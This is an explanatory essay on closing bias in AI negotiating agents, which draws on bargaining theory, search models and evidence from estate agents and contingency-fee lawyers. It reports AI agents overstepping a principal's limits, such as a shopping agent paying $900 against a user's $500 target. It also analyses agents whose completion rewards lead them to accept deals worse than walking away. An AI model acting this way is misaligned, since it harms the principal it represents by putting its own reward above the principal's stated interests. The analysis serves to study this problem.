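# Whether AI negotiators favour closing a deal over the interests of the people they represent

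## What a negotiator's client needs: good deals and the freedom to refuse bad ones

An AI negotiator is a program that exchanges offers with another party and can agree terms on behalf of a person or firm, known as the principal. Most current ones run on a large language model, a system that learns from text and writes text in reply, so they can negotiate prices, delivery dates and payment terms in ordinary sentences. Lawyers, estate agents and company buyers also act for principals, and people have long worried that their incentives may differ from their principals' interests. The same worry applies to AI negotiators.

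An AI agent that is rewarded for reaching agreement may close a deal when its principal would do better to walk away. This completion reward may be money or a score in training, and the agent receives it whatever the terms of the deal. It may produce closing bias, a tendency to value agreement above what it is worth to the principal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a study of supply contracts, Liang and Xu (2026) ask whether AI agents "advance their principals' economic interests", rather than whether they bargain like people. Answering their question for a particular deal requires knowing what the principal would have had without it.

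### The price of a car

An owner is selling her car and has an AI agent to deal with buyers. If the talks with one buyer fail, she will sell the car some other way. Roger Fisher and William Ury named this kind of fallback a BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, in their 1981 book *Getting to Yes*. The BATNA is a course of action, and her walk-away value is what it is worth to her after the costs of pursuing it. For this car, that value is $11,400 after allowing for the trouble and risk of finding another buyer.

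Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, tries to clear up some confusion caused by the idea's original wording. *Getting to Yes* described the alternative as what a party can obtain "without negotiating", but the alternative to a deal with one buyer is very often a deal with another. Sebenius also objects to people saying they have no BATNA, because something always follows a refusal, even if the owner just keeps a car she no longer wants. His rule is that the least acceptable agreement should be worth at least the expected value of whatever would follow a "no". That value can change during the talks. If a second buyer calls with a better bid, the owner's $11,400 is out of date, and so is any instruction to the agent that relies on it.

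Her reservation price is the lowest price she should accept, at which a deal is worth exactly as much to her as walking away. If she cares only about money, it is also $11,400. Suppose the buyer's reservation price, the most the buyer should pay, is $12,400. The bargaining range, often called the zone of possible agreement or ZOPA, then runs from $11,400 to $12,400, and any price inside it leaves both sides at least as well off as no deal.

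Surplus is the gain from a deal over walking away. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a test of language models on bargaining exercises from business schools, write it as

s = u − b

where u is what the deal is worth to one party and b is what that party gets if the talks fail. At $11,800 the owner's surplus is 11,800 − 11,400 = $400 and the buyer's is 12,400 − 11,800 = $600. Together they gain $1,000, and they would gain the same $1,000 at any other price in the range, because the price only divides it. (Zhu and colleagues count a deal as possible only if both sides strictly prefer it to walking away. On that stricter definition the two end points drop out, where one side is indifferent.)

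The range can also be empty. A buyer who values the car at only $11,000 has no reason to offer a price that the owner should accept. A sale between them would have a joint surplus of 11,000 − 11,400 = −$400, because the car is worth more elsewhere. Better bargaining will not help, so the right result is no deal.

### Three ways to get it wrong

Suppose the agent accepts a bid of $11,000. The owner now has $400 less than she would have had by walking away. This is a below-limit deal: an agreement worth less to the principal than no agreement. When the principal is the buyer, the same error is agreeing to a price that is too high. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a study of shopping agents in which a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, and the agent closed at $900. The agent clearly exceeded its user's constraint, as the article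 notes. The phone may still have been worth $900 to the buyer, since a budget can differ from a reservation price, but the agent should not have decided that for the buyer.

Suppose the buyer who would go to $12,400 bids $11,800, and the agent accepts at once. The owner is $400 better off than without a deal, so nothing has gone wrong in the first sense, but she might have got up to $600 more. A cheap deal is an agreement inside the bargaining range that gives up surplus the agent could have kept. It is harder to prove than the first kind of failure because the agent cannot see the buyer's limit. If that limit had been $11,800, the agent could not have got more. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School tells negotiators to estimate the other side's reservation point before they start, but the estimate can be wrong. In an experiment, researchers set both limits and can measure exactly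 how much an agent gave up, but in a real sale the owner would probably never find out.

The third error is a missed deal, a negotiation that fails even though the bargaining range is not empty. The buyer again bids $11,800, but the agent turns it down, the buyer leaves, and the owner falls back on her $11,400. She loses $400, as much as in the below-limit deal, but there is no bad contract as evidence of the loss.

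Closing bias produces both below-limit deals and cheap deals. An agent that gives extra weight to agreement may accept a price under $11,400. It will also stop asking for more too soon when a bid is good, because countering $11,800 with $12,200 risks losing the buyer. Missed deals come from the opposite fault, refusing too readily. An agent that always walked away would never make a below-limit deal, but it would be useless. A careless fix for closing bias can push an agent in this direction. The owner might tell her agent to refuse anything under $12,000, or a developer might penalize it in training for every low price. Either step would prevent a sale at $11,000 but could also prevent one at $11,800.

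For the same reason, the deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement, is a poor measure by itself. If six out of ten buyers will not go as high as $11,400, the best possible deal rate for this owner is 40 per cent. An agent that reaches a deal with all ten has agreed to a loss in six of those negotiations.

A refusal does not have to end the talks. Sebenius distinguishes a "tactical no", which turns down an offer in the hope of a better one, from a "no to re-set", after which the negotiator works on improving the alternatives and may return, and a "final no". The owner's agent needs all three. If a buyer works out that the agent can never give a final no, the buyer has little reason to improve an offer after a tactical one. Sebenius quotes Robert Rubin, the former US Treasury Secretary, as saying that a visible willingness to leave strengthens a negotiator's position and that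 "sometimes you are better off not getting to yes". Sebenius is more cautious than some of the dealmakers he quotes, and thinks it too strong to claim that a person who cannot walk away cannot negotiate. He also notes that better alternatives do not always help, giving the example of someone who lets a spouse know that an excellent replacement is waiting.

### What winning means

Here a negotiator succeeds by serving its principal. The sale at $11,800 gains the owner $400 and the buyer $600, and the buyer's gain counts neither for nor against the deal unless the owner cares about it. An agent that put beating the buyer first might refuse the sale because the buyer gained more, and the owner would lose her $400.

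The owner can often do better for herself by making the buyer better off. Suppose she has a set of winter tyres worth $50 to her and $300 to the buyer. Adding them to the sale creates $250 of new surplus, and raising the price by $150 would then leave her $100 better off and the buyer $150 better off. Zhu and colleagues distinguish this kind of value creation from value claiming, which is the contest over shares of the surplus. An agent that focuses only on claiming value may never ask about the tyres.

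*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with each other in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warmth was consistently associated with better outcomes, according to *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator*, a summary from MIT Sloan, the business school where most of the team works. One entrant told an agent that fairness did not matter, "only winning". PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that opposing agents routinely walked away from it, which meant a missed deal whenever terms acceptable to both sides existed. The agents differed in many other ways too, so the association is only limited evidence that warmth improves outcomes. Warmth can also be combined with firm bargaining, as in a successful agent called "Therapist 2.0",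 which was instructed to build rapport first and then use what it had learned to claim value.

The principal may also care about more than the price. She may want the money quickly, dislike the risk that a buyer drops out, or want to stay on good terms with someone. The agent should account for each of these wishes, either in her walk-away value or in the value of a particular deal. If she is moving abroad on Friday and has no time to look for another buyer, her alternative is worse, and her walk-away value might fall to $10,900. The bid of $11,000 is then a good one. If she would accept $300 less to sell the car to a neighbour, her alternative has not changed, but this particular deal is worth $300 more to her than its price. Her reservation price for the neighbour is $11,400 − $300 = $11,100, even though her walk-away value is still $11,400. The agent should count each wish only once. If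 her hurry has already lowered the walk-away value, adding a bonus for a quick sale would make some bad bids look good.

A low price is therefore not enough to show closing bias. An agent that sells to the neighbour at $11,200 may be doing what the owner asked. It is biased if the agent, rather than the owner, decided that goodwill was worth $300, because agreement is pleasant or because it is rewarded for reaching one. To distinguish these cases, researchers usually fix the values beforehand. Zhu and colleagues assign every possible contract a payoff for each side, and Liang and Xu give their agents the profit formulas.

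### Where AI agents already negotiate

Supplier contracts are the most established use. The payments news outlet PYMNTS reported in July 2026 that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators at scale and that the resulting terms are binding. Walmart uses agents from Pactum to discuss payment terms and price discounts with its suppliers, according to Procurement Magazine (2026). Liang and Xu describe this as work on "tail-spend" contracts, the many small purchases that human buyers don't have time to negotiate individually. They list Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit as firms that manage procurement negotiations for companies such as Boeing and BP. For these uses they mostly cite the vendors' own websites, which establish that the products exist but provide little evidence of how well they bargain. Liang and Xu also point out that such automation multiplies systematic errors along with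 the gains. A habit that loses $400 on one car is a minor problem, but if repeated across thousands of suppliers it would in effect become company policy without anyone having chosen it.

CarEdge, an American car-buying service, offers car buyers an agent that sets up its own email address and telephone number and contacts dealers for them (Fortune, 2025). By 22 October 2026, CarEdge (2026) had counted 157,314 negotiations and $74.1 million in savings. It counts every session in which the agent contacts dealers as a negotiation, but only 64 per cent of them drew any response. It calculates the saving as the difference between the highest quote and the last quote for the same vehicle, which ignores the buyer's alternatives. Measured the same way, an agent that talked a buyer up from $10,400 to $11,000 for the owner's car would report a gain of $600, even though the sale left her $400 worse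 off than no sale. CarEdge's customers may well have got good deals, but its figures cannot show whether they did.

Car dealers also use software to negotiate. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, June 2026) reports that a dealership withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a car because the offer was too good. The dealership, which was the chatbot's principal, decided that it didn't want those terms only after the chatbot had offered them.

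The picture is more mixed for everyday consumer prices. Liang and Xu mention FishBargain, which haggles for individual sellers on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu, and Alibaba's Accio, whose agents negotiate prices with suppliers. Meta (2026) has added AI to Facebook Marketplace that answers buyers' inquiries for the seller. That is not bargaining, but *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that such tools also draft offers. The paper describes current systems as built mainly to keep the conversation running smoothly, with little strategy behind the replies. Sales with AI agents on both sides still happen mostly in experiments, such as Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long marketplace among the company's employees.

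### How a language model learns

The agents in all these cases get their habits partly from their instructions and partly from training, which usually has three stages. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, which teaches it to imitate human writing. Next, people compare the model's answers, and developers adjust it towards the preferred ones. Finally, the model attempts tasks, and developers strengthen whatever behaviour earned a high score, a method known as reinforcement learning.

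What the agent learns in that last stage depends heavily on what the score measures. Liu and colleagues trained a selling agent by rewarding it for the surplus from its deals and penalising it for agreeing to a price below its private minimum. A developer could just as easily give the agent a point for every sale.

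## How a reward for closing lowers the price an agent will accept

An agent that earns a point for every sale gains something from closing that its principal does not. To serve the owner, the agent should agree only if the deal is worth at least the walk-away value, which for the car is $11,400. But an agent with its own reward at stake compares what it will receive if the sale goes through with what it will receive if the buyer leaves. The $11,400 is so far only an assumption, and it needs a better basis before we calculate how far the reward can move the agent's limit.

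### Where the walk-away value comes from

Economists calculate values like this with search theory. McCall's *Economics of Information and Job Search* (1970) models an unemployed worker who receives one job offer per period and pays a fixed cost for each period of searching. The worker knows how offers are distributed but not what the next one will be. The best policy is to reject every offer below a critical value and take the first one that reaches it. At the critical value, the cost of waiting for one more offer equals the expected gain from it.

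Someone selling a car has much the same problem. Suppose that one bid arrives each week, that it is equally likely to fall anywhere between $9,000 and $12,000, and that each week of waiting costs the owner $60 in insurance, parking and lost value. Call the critical price R. The next bid will exceed R with probability (12,000 − R)/3,000, and when it does, the average excess is (12,000 − R)/2. The product of the two is the expected gain from waiting, so R must satisfy

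60 = (12,000 − R)² / 6,000

which gives (12,000 − R)² = 360,000 and R = $11,400.

The result is easy to check. One bid in five reaches $11,400, so the owner waits five weeks on average, at a cost of $300. The bids she accepts average $11,700, which leaves her with $11,400 after that cost. Continuing to search is therefore worth $11,400 to her each time she turns a buyer down. If keeping the car were worth more than that, she should not be selling it. McCall describes workers in the same position as dropouts, who do better by not searching.

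The model assumes that the seller knows the distribution of bids. *Optimal Strategies for Selling an Asset* examines when the same kind of policy still works for a seller who has to learn the distribution as bids come in. McCall shows that a searcher who is too pessimistic about the distribution stops too early. In the car example, an agent that wrongly believes bids run from $8,400 to $11,400 will calculate a critical price of $10,800. It will then accept deals below the limit even if nobody has rewarded it for closing, and an observer who sees only the low prices could easily mistake the effect of its mistaken belief for closing bias.

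The model also lets the owner wait as long as she likes. In *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers* (2025), the seller must sell by a given deadline, as the owner would if she were moving abroad. If she has time for only three weekly bids, she must take the third if she refuses the first two. The third bid would average $10,500, less $60 for the extra week, so she should accept a second bid above $10,440. The same calculation gives a minimum of about $10,790 for the first bid, well below the $11,400 she should hold out for when she has no deadline.

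### A bonus for closing

Now give the agent a contract. It receives a bonus of $30 if the car sells, plus 5 per cent of the owner's gain over $11,400. If the price is lower than $11,400, the contract deducts 5 per cent of the shortfall. At a price p, the agent's pay is

30 + 0.05 × (p − 11,400)

and if this buyer leaves, it gets nothing. It therefore prefers a sale at any price for which its pay is above zero. Its limit is 11,400 − 30/0.05 = $10,800, or in general R − B/s, where B is the bonus and s is the agent's share of the gain.

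A $30 bonus is worth as much to the agent as $600 on the car's price, because the agent receives only five cents of each extra dollar. If the buyer's final bid is $11,000, accepting it loses the owner $400 but earns the agent $10, which is the $30 bonus minus 5 per cent of the owner's loss. Raising the agent's share to 20 per cent would raise its limit to $11,250, because the bonus would then be worth only $150 on the price. Lowering the share would lower the limit. An agent gains from a sale at any price if it has no share, as when it earns one point per sale regardless of terms, or if its contract never deducts anything for a bad price.

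The bonus also leads the agent to accept lower prices. Suppose the buyer has offered $11,800, and the agent can either accept or ask for $12,200, which the buyer will either agree to or walk away from. The owner gains $400 for certain if the agent accepts and $800 if the higher price succeeds, so the agent should ask whenever the chance of success is above 50 per cent. But the agent is paid $50 at $11,800 and $70 at $12,200, so it will ask only if the chance is above 50/70, or about 71 per cent. When the chance is between 50 and 71 per cent, the agent accepts $11,800 although the owner would want it to ask for more.

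All of this assumes that the agent loses its bonus when the buyer leaves. If the agent keeps the job until someone buys the car, it will eventually collect the $30 anyway, so the bonus doesn't affect its choice between this buyer and the next. The formula R − B/s therefore applies to one-off negotiations, or to an agent whose principal replaces it after a failure. It also applies to a language model in training if developers score each negotiation separately and give no reward for walking away.

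### A commission and the cost of effort

An agent that keeps the job can still close too early if waiting is expensive for it. Suppose it receives 5 per cent of the sale price, as an estate agent might, and that each week of showing the car and answering buyers costs it $12 in effort. It will hold out only until the cost of another week equals its own expected gain, so its critical price r satisfies

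12 = 0.05 × (12,000 − r)² / 6,000

Dividing both sides by 0.05 turns the $12 into $240. The agent therefore behaves as the owner would if waiting cost her $240 a week instead of $60, and its limit is again $10,800. This happens because the agent pays the whole cost of its effort but receives only 5 per cent of any improvement in price. It would choose the owner's limit only if its effort cost 5 per cent of her $60, or $3 a week.

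The owner loses less than the $600 gap between the two limits. An agent with a limit of $10,800 often receives a bid well above it, and the quicker sale saves the owner some waiting. The table gives the owner's average result, before commission, for several limits.

| Lowest price the agent accepts | Average wait | Average sale price | Owner's waiting cost | Left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
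| $10,800 | 2.5 weeks | $11,400 | $150 | $11,250 |
| $11,400 | 5 weeks | $11,700 | $300 | $11,400 |
| $11,700 | 10 weeks | $11,850 | $600 | $11,250 |
| $11,800 | 15 weeks | $11,900 | $900 | $11,000 |

The commission agent's low limit of $10,800 costs her $150 on average, ten times the $15 that the agent gains. After its own costs, the agent earns an average of $540 with that limit and would earn $525 with hers.

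Commission can also make an agent hold out too long. Software may need very little effort to keep a car on the market. If a week of negotiating cost the agent 75 cents, its limit under the same equation would be $11,700. It would then hold out for ten weeks on average, at the owner's expense, and she would again lose $150. So a developer can't assume that an estate agent's contract will give a program the same incentives it gives an estate agent.

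The owner's critical price of $11,400 ignores the commission she pays. If she keeps only 95 per cent of the sale price, each better bid is worth slightly less to her, and her critical price falls to about $11,384. The model also assumes that a bid arrives every week whatever the asking price, and that buyers never haggle. *The Home Selling Problem* (Merlo, Ortalo-Magné and Rust, 2013) offers a fuller model, in which a homeowner sets a list price, reconsiders it every week and maximises the sale price after commission and other costs. Buyers arrive less often when the list price is higher. The homeowner still has a reservation price, but unlike the car owner's, it can change from week to week.

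### What happens to the price when a deal is possible

In search theory, the seller can only accept or reject the bids that arrive. Bargaining theory tries to predict the price when two parties can negotiate it. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) measured each party's gain relative to the outcome if they fail to cooperate, now usually called the disagreement point. He required that no other available deal be better for both parties, that removing options they would not have chosen leave the result unchanged, and that parties in symmetrical positions gain equally. The only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two gains.

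When the parties bargain only over money and value each dollar equally, this means equal profit. If the disagreement point is the owner's walk-away value of $11,400 and the buyer's limit of $12,400, the product is

(p − 11,400) × (12,400 − p)

which is largest at $11,900, where each side gains $500. A better alternative moves the price. If the owner's walk-away value rises to $11,800, the predicted price rises to $12,100.

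A completion reward lowers the predicted price. The agent with the $30 bonus and the 5 per cent share gains nothing from a sale at $10,800, so $10,800 replaces $11,400 in the formula and the predicted price falls to $11,600. The owner still gains $200 from the sale, but that is $300 less than she would have gained with an agent that shared her interests. Nash assumes that both sides know each other's preferences, so this result holds exactly only if the buyer knows about the bonus.

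Whether the walk-away value belongs in the formula is disputed. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, criticise treating an outside offer as the disagreement point. They analysed bargaining as a game of offers and replies, and concluded that an outside offer should not affect the deal unless a bargainer would really leave to take it. Suppose the owner keeps using the car during a deadlock, and that keeping it is worth $10,000 to her. An equal split between $10,000 and $12,400 gives a price of $11,200. If another dealer offers $11,000, her threat to leave is not believable, because she can get more by staying. If the dealer offers $11,400, she would leave for it, so the buyer has to match it but need not go higher. The price is then $11,400, whereas putting the outside offer into Nash's formula gave $11,900.

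Binmore and his co-authors found in their experiment that this prediction did better than the conventional one. Other experiments have given the theory less support. In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied outside options, the cost of delay, the risk that talks would end and who moved first. The data largely refuted the predictions, and players without an outside option demanded more than they should have. Still, behaviour tended to differ more where the theory predicted larger differences. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had people earn their disagreement payoffs and found that they still made too little use of a strong position. So neither formula reliably predicts the exact price people will agree on. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that good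 alternatives help, though often less than they could.

The alternative may also be another negotiation. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (Abreu and Manea, 2025) models a seller who places no value on keeping the item and can approach either of two buyers in each round. One of the two, picked at random from the seller and the chosen buyer, then proposes a price. If everyone behaves the same way in every round and delay reduces the value of a deal only slightly, the result matches the outside option principle: the seller gets half the high buyer's value or the whole of the low buyer's value, whichever is greater. But if behaviour can depend on earlier rounds, other outcomes are possible, including prices below what the second buyer would be willing to pay. This happens when the seller almost always goes back to the buyer who has just disagreed with her, so the two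 buyers barely compete. An AI agent with a strong habit of continuing the current conversation could waste a good alternative in the same way, even if it knew exactly what the alternative was worth.

### Why a good agent misses some deals

So far the agent has either known the buyer's limit or waited for bids. In most negotiations both limits are private, and each side has a reason to pretend its own is tighter than it is. As a result, some deals that would benefit both sides fail even though both bargain sensibly.

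In 1983, Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed a simple version of this problem in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*. A buyer and a seller each submit a sealed price, and they trade at the midpoint only if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Suppose both limits are equally likely to fall anywhere between $9,000 and $12,000, and each side knows only its own. In the standard equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, a seller with a limit of $9,600 asks for $10,150 and a buyer with a limit of $10,200 offers $10,050. They don't trade, although any price between $9,600 and $10,200 would have left both at least as well off. In this equilibrium, a sale happens only if the buyer's limit is at least $750 above the seller's.

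As a result, only about 56 per cent of the worthwhile deals go through, but these include all the most valuable ones, so the parties still realise about 84 per cent of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that if the two ranges of limits overlap, every value in them is possible, and either party is free to stay out, no set of bargaining rules can make all worthwhile trades happen without an outside subsidy. They also showed that in the example with uniform limits, no other rules give higher total expected gains than the sealed-price game. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception to the theorem in which each party's limit can take only two values and a fixed price makes every worthwhile trade happen. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* points out that the proof assumes quasi-linear preferences, which roughly means that an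 extra dollar matters equally whether or not the person gets the item, and finds natural cases where efficient trade is possible without that assumption.

A demanding bargainer risks losing deals with small gains to get a better price on the rest. If the seller with a limit of $9,600 asks for $10,150, she sells to 55 per cent of possible buyers and gains $454 on average, counting failed negotiations as zero. If she instead sends an agent that values any closing at an extra $600, it will behave as if the limit were $9,000 and ask for $9,750. If buyers don't know about the bias and bid as before, the deal rate rises to 75 per cent, but her average gain falls to $394. None of the agent's deals is below her limit, and some are good deals she would otherwise have missed, but she is worse off overall because the agent gets a lower price on every sale she would have made anyway. An evaluation that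 counted only agreements and breaches of the limit would rank this agent above one that served her better.

The best possible deal rate therefore depends on how the test's designers set the limits. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) adapted the sealed-price game for language models, adding messages and up to six rounds. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, and both agents scored zero if they failed to agree. Five off-the-shelf models, each bargaining with a copy of itself, reached agreement in 97.5 to 100 per cent of negotiations. Because there was always a price within both limits, the high rate is not evidence of closing bias, and the test cannot show whether the models would have refused a bad deal. Zhu and colleagues checked for this before their main comparison, admitting only models that reliably walked away when no price fell within both limits.

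Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own bargaining profit. When they trained the buyer and seller together, bargaining became more aggressive, the results favoured the seller, and total welfare fell below that of the untrained agents. Every completed deal in their game yields the full joint surplus, whatever the price, so welfare must have fallen because the agents demanded too much of each other and missed deals.

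### Sending someone tougher than the principal

A seller might get a higher price by sending an agent whose preferences or orders are tougher than her own, which economists call strategic delegation. Suppose the owner's contract pays the agent only for what it gets above $11,800. The agent gains nothing from a price below that, so Nash's formula now splits the range between $11,800 and $12,400 and predicts a price of $12,100. That is $200 more than the $11,900 predicted if the owner negotiates for herself, because the agent would refuse deals that she would accept.

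The buyer can do the same. If the buyer's agent refuses to pay more than $11,600 while the owner's agent refuses to take less than $11,800, there is no sale, and the principals lose a joint surplus of $1,000. The sale can still go through if their limits happen to meet. Suppose both agents are told to trade only at $12,000 or better for their own side. Neither principal can then gain by changing only her own agent's orders, since tougher orders would prevent the sale and softer ones would give money away. But the same is true of $11,500 or any other price in the range, and the theory gives the principals no basis for choosing among these prices.

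Even against a buyer with no agent, the tactic works only if the buyer can see the agent's orders. A buyer who can't see them will make the same offers whatever they are. The agent can claim to have a minimum of $11,800, but any agent could say that, so a sensible buyer will discount it. A secret minimum also makes the agent refuse some offers the owner would have wanted. In the search example, where bids don't depend on how tough the agent is, the table shows that a limit of $11,800 leaves the owner with $11,000 on average. This is $400 less than she would get with her own limit, and a larger loss than the overeager commission agent causes.

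The orders also have to be hard to change. Suppose the buyer knows the minimum is $11,800 but has offered $11,700 and refuses to go higher. The owner would gain $300 from accepting, so she has good reason to relax the order once the talks stall, and a buyer who expects this will wait. An agent that consults the owner before walking away gives her the chance to relax it. This helps avoid missed deals but weakens any tough position the agent has taken.

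Secrecy makes less difference with completion rewards. A buyer who knows about the agent's $30 bonus can push for $11,600 instead of $11,900, because the lowest price the agent will really accept is $10,800. Hiding the bonus removes that advantage, but the agent still knows what it will earn, so it will accept $11,000 if it believes that is the buyer's last offer.

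## What human agents do when they are paid on completion

People have long negotiated under contracts like the car agent's, so there is evidence on whether they behave as the formulas predict. Most of it concerns estate agents, lawyers and banks that advise on takeovers. Researchers who study these trades can rarely see a client's walk-away value, which was given in the car example. They have to infer closing bias from comparisons, and most of the disagreement is about whether those comparisons are fair.

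### Estate agents who sell their own homes

An estate agent gets a small share of the price when she sells a client's house but keeps nearly all of it when she sells her own. Comparing the two kinds of sale might therefore show what commission costs the client. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, made this comparison using nearly 100,000 home sales in suburban Chicago, about 3,300 of them by agents who owned the house. After allowing for the features they could observe, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7 per cent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

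On a $300,000 house, 3.7 per cent is $11,100. An agent who receives 1.5 per cent of the price loses only about $167 of commission if her client sells for that much less, and she avoids more than a week of showings. The client is better off with the quicker sale only if each extra day costs her almost $1,170, and few houses cost that much to keep.

An estate agent can't accept a bid alone, because the owner has to sign. Levitt and Syverson argue that agents use their better knowledge of the market to convince clients to sell too cheaply and too quickly. If so, the gap should be wider where clients know less, and Levitt and Syverson found that it was. Such a client resembles McCall's pessimistic searcher, but the pessimism comes from the agent.

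*Conflicts between principals and agents* (Rutherford, Springer and Yavas, 2005) found an even larger premium in Texas. Its data covered more than 300,000 listings and 193,007 sales between 1998 and 2002. Agents' own houses sold for about 4.5 per cent more than clients' houses, but no faster or slower. This doesn't fit easily with the simplest account of closing bias, because in the search model an owner who holds out for a better price has to wait longer for it, as the Chicago agents did. Something else may explain the Texas premium, such as agents putting more effort into their own sales, knowing more about buyers, or owning better houses.

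Both teams acknowledged that last possibility. Levitt and Syverson worried that agents' own houses are attractive in ways that are hard to measure, and they tried to control for this with 61 words and phrases from the listings. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, used many more. They drew on the written remarks that agents add to a listing, which can show that one house has a custom kitchen while a similar one nearby needs cosmetic work. In each of two cities, Atlanta and Phoenix, a statistical procedure selected about 600 words and phrases that helped predict either the price or whether an agent owned the house, since leaving out either kind could distort the comparison.

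When Liu and colleagues left out the text, they found a premium of 3 to 4 per cent in both cities, close to the earlier results. When they included it, the premium fell to 1.7 per cent in Phoenix and was no longer statistically significant in Atlanta. In a narrower sample of more closely matched Phoenix houses, it was also not statistically significant in 2000–2003 and 2007–2009, the years before and after the housing boom. Simulations suggested that the method would have detected an economically meaningful effect. Liu and colleagues concluded that much of the premium had come from details that buyers could see but earlier models had left out.

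This is a serious challenge, but adjusting for the remarks may remove a little too much, because agents write them. If an agent describes her own kitchen more carefully than a client's, part of her extra effort is in the text, and a model that adjusts for the text will treat that effort as a feature of the house. Liu and colleagues would presumably reply that most of their terms record facts a buyer can check, such as new paint or new appliances. But even those facts can reflect how well an agent serves a client. An agent who paints her own house before selling it, but never suggests this to a client, has served the client less well. That failure is different from accepting a bid too early, and a fix aimed at closing bias would not address it.

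Another rival explanation is that some clients are less patient. A client may have a job to start in another city, and if she tells her agent that speed matters more than price, an agent who accepts a lower price is following her wishes. Neither of the two original studies could observe such wishes. The commission that agents save on their own homes probably explains much less. In the car example, a 5 per cent commission on every possible sale moved the owner's critical price by only about $16.

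In *The Relative Performance of Real Estate Marketing Platforms*, Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magné (2009) compared house sales in Madison, Wisconsin, by owners who advertised on a For-Sale-By-Owner website and owners who hired an agent and used the agents' shared listing service. Before commission, the website sellers got prices no lower than the others, but they took longer to sell and were less likely to sell at all. Agents therefore appear to provide speed and a better chance of a sale, with no clear gain in price, which is roughly what one would expect from people paid on completion. But Hendel and colleagues also found signs that patient sellers chose the website, and those sellers would have waited longer anyway. The price result also limits the case against agents. If agents were pushing prices well below what owners could get alone, the website sellers' prices should have been higher,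 unless their lack of skill cancelled out the difference.

Together, the housing studies support a small closing bias at most, and perhaps none in some markets. Even the full 3.7 per cent would mainly be evidence that agents accept low prices. A client who gets $11,100 less than her agent would have got may still be far better off than if she had not sold.

### Lawyers with a share of the settlement

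A lawyer on a contingency fee receives a share of whatever the client recovers, often a third, and nothing if the case fails. Like an estate agent on commission, the lawyer does all the extra work and gets only part of what it brings in. *Some Agency Problems in Settlement* (Miller, 1987) is a standard reference for the resulting conflict of interest, and Calandrillo (2024) restates the argument with an economic model and some refinements from behavioural economics.

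Suppose a lawyer will be paid a third of whatever an injured client recovers, and the defendant offers $60,000 to settle. A trial would bring $90,000 on average, and preparing for it would take $15,000 worth of the lawyer's time. The client would keep $40,000 from the settlement or an average of $60,000 from the trial, so she should refuse the offer if she doesn't mind the risk and the delay. The lawyer would keep $20,000 from the settlement but an average of only $15,000 from the trial, after subtracting the value of his time. He therefore prefers to settle for anything above $45,000, half of the $90,000 the client should hold out for. The decision is legally hers, but *Contingent Fees* points out that plaintiffs often leave it to the lawyer's judgement.

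Paying by the hour creates the opposite problem. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (2001), in *Aligning the Interests of Lawyers and Clients*, warn that an hourly lawyer may reject a settlement that the client would do better to accept, because a trial means more paid hours. Their remedy keeps the contingency fee but reimburses some of the lawyer's costs, so that his share of the costs equals his share of the recovery. In the example, he would get back two-thirds of his $15,000. The lowest settlement he would accept would then rise from $45,000 to $75,000, the same minimum a client would choose if she paid for the whole trial herself.

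Whether lawyers act on these incentives is harder to establish. Thomason (1991), in *Are Attorneys Paid What They're Worth?*, sided with the conventional view that contingency fees lead to settlements that are too low. Helland and Tabarrok (2003), in *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation*, used data from a cross-section of American states in 1992 and from Florida medical malpractice claims before and after a law limited contingency fees. They found that cases settled sooner under contingency fees and that hourly fees encouraged weaker suits. Class actions also settle earlier in courts that award lawyers a percentage of the recovery than in courts that base fees on hours worked.

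This fits Miller's argument, but it would also fit if contingency lawyers settle at the right time and hourly lawyers drag cases out. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing what the settled cases were worth, and the best evidence of that would be a verdict, which a settled case never reaches.

Other findings weaken the case against contingency fees. The Civil Litigation Research Project, an American study of ordinary lawsuits, found that contingent-fee and hourly lawyers seemed to behave similarly, contrary to the theory, and that plaintiffs did better when their lawyers emphasised settlement. However, the lawyers and clients chose each other, so the similarity could hide differences in the cases they took on.

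New York has better records than most places because its courts have, since 1957, required contingent-fee lawyers to file a closing statement with the amount recovered, the fee and the expenses. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) analysed these statements for 2004 to 2013. Lawyers settled 84 per cent of the cases, a high rate compared with earlier studies. On average, settled and litigated cases recovered almost exactly the same amount. If the lawyers had been settling for half of what a trial would bring, as the lawyer in the example would, one might expect litigated cases to recover far more.

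That inference works only if the two groups of cases were alike, and they probably weren't. Defendants have good reason to settle strong claims and fight weak ones. If the settled claims were stronger on average, they should have recovered more than the litigated ones, and an equal average would suggest that lawyers had settled them for too little. The New York figures are therefore weaker evidence against underselling than they first appear, though they do show how common settlement is in this work. *Bargaining Impediments and Settlement Behavior*, a book chapter by legal scholars, suggests that litigators are at least as much "friends of the deal" as they are pit bulls, but this is based more on the writers' experience than on measurement.

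### Plaintiffs who refused too much

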